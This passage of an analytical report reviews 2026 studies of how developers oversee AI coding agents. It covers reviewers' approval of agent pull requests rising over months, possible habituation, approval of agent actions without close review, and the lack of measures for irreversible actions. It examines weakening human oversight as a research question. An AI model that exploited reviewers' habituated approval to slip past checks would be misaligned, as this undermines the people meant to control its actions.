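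The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and may also include differences in which activities each developer prefers to delegate. For example, one developer may trust an agent with documentation but not deployment, while another does the reverse. The model can't separate these preferences from measurement error because each developer rated each activity only once. If preferences account for much of the remainder, an analyst should compare each user's work on a task with the same user's earlier work on it.

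The survey also shows that reading differences between people as changes within them can be misleading. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who delegate more may be more likely to encounter problems, which is a more plausible explanation than that hearing about an incident makes people careless.

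### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does find a change within individual code reviewers. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents on GitHub, over about seven months of 2025. It split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period, and the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. With equal weight for each reviewer, the rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, so a few busy reviewers can't explain the result. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

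Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise of 14.5 points, but the rise of about six points is a better estimate of individual change. For the larger figure, they pooled all the reviews, ordered them by how many the reviewer had already done, and compared the first tenth with the last. If they formed the tenths after pooling, only people with many reviews could appear in the last one. The comparison would then have the same problem as the Claude Code curves.

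The reviewers may have become less careful, since their inline comments became fewer and shorter, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than well-founded trust. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. They had no measure of code quality, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, which makes a general loss of standards less likely but doesn't show whether reviewers became habituated to the agents or the agents improved.

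Yu and colleagues tried to separate experience from the passage of time by fitting a regression for each reviewer. More experience went with more approvals for 65% of the reviewers they could analyse, while later dates had little effect on average. This is some evidence that experience is the cause. However, the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, and each person's experience increases with the date, so the regressions can't separate the two very precisely. The regressions also exclude 57 reviewers who always or never approved.

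Approving code differs from approving an action, since a team can often revise code before releasing it. Wu and colleagues found that care with code doesn't necessarily carry over to actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That gap could be due to chance. Researchers therefore can't use a fall in care over code to estimate a fall in care over emails, payments or deletions.

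### No published benchmark for irreversible actions

No study published in 2026 appears to apply user constants to people's approvals of agent actions, or to irreversible actions. Even basic research on these decisions is recent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, states that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests from coding agents.

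*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses the closest statistical model. The experiment compares ways of limiting what an agent may do, and its model includes a random intercept for each participant, which allows some people to be consistently more permissive than others. But it was a one-off study, so it can't show whether anyone's habits changed over months of use.

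An analyst therefore has no published figure to check the example platform's result for existing users against. The Bing Copilot study makes a small change among existing users plausible, but the GitHub study is a reason to keep looking for a larger one. Companies that run agents are in the best position to publish such a figure. Anthropic, for example, can already link a person's Claude Code sessions over time, so it could publish the approval curve again, comparing each user only with their own earlier sessions.
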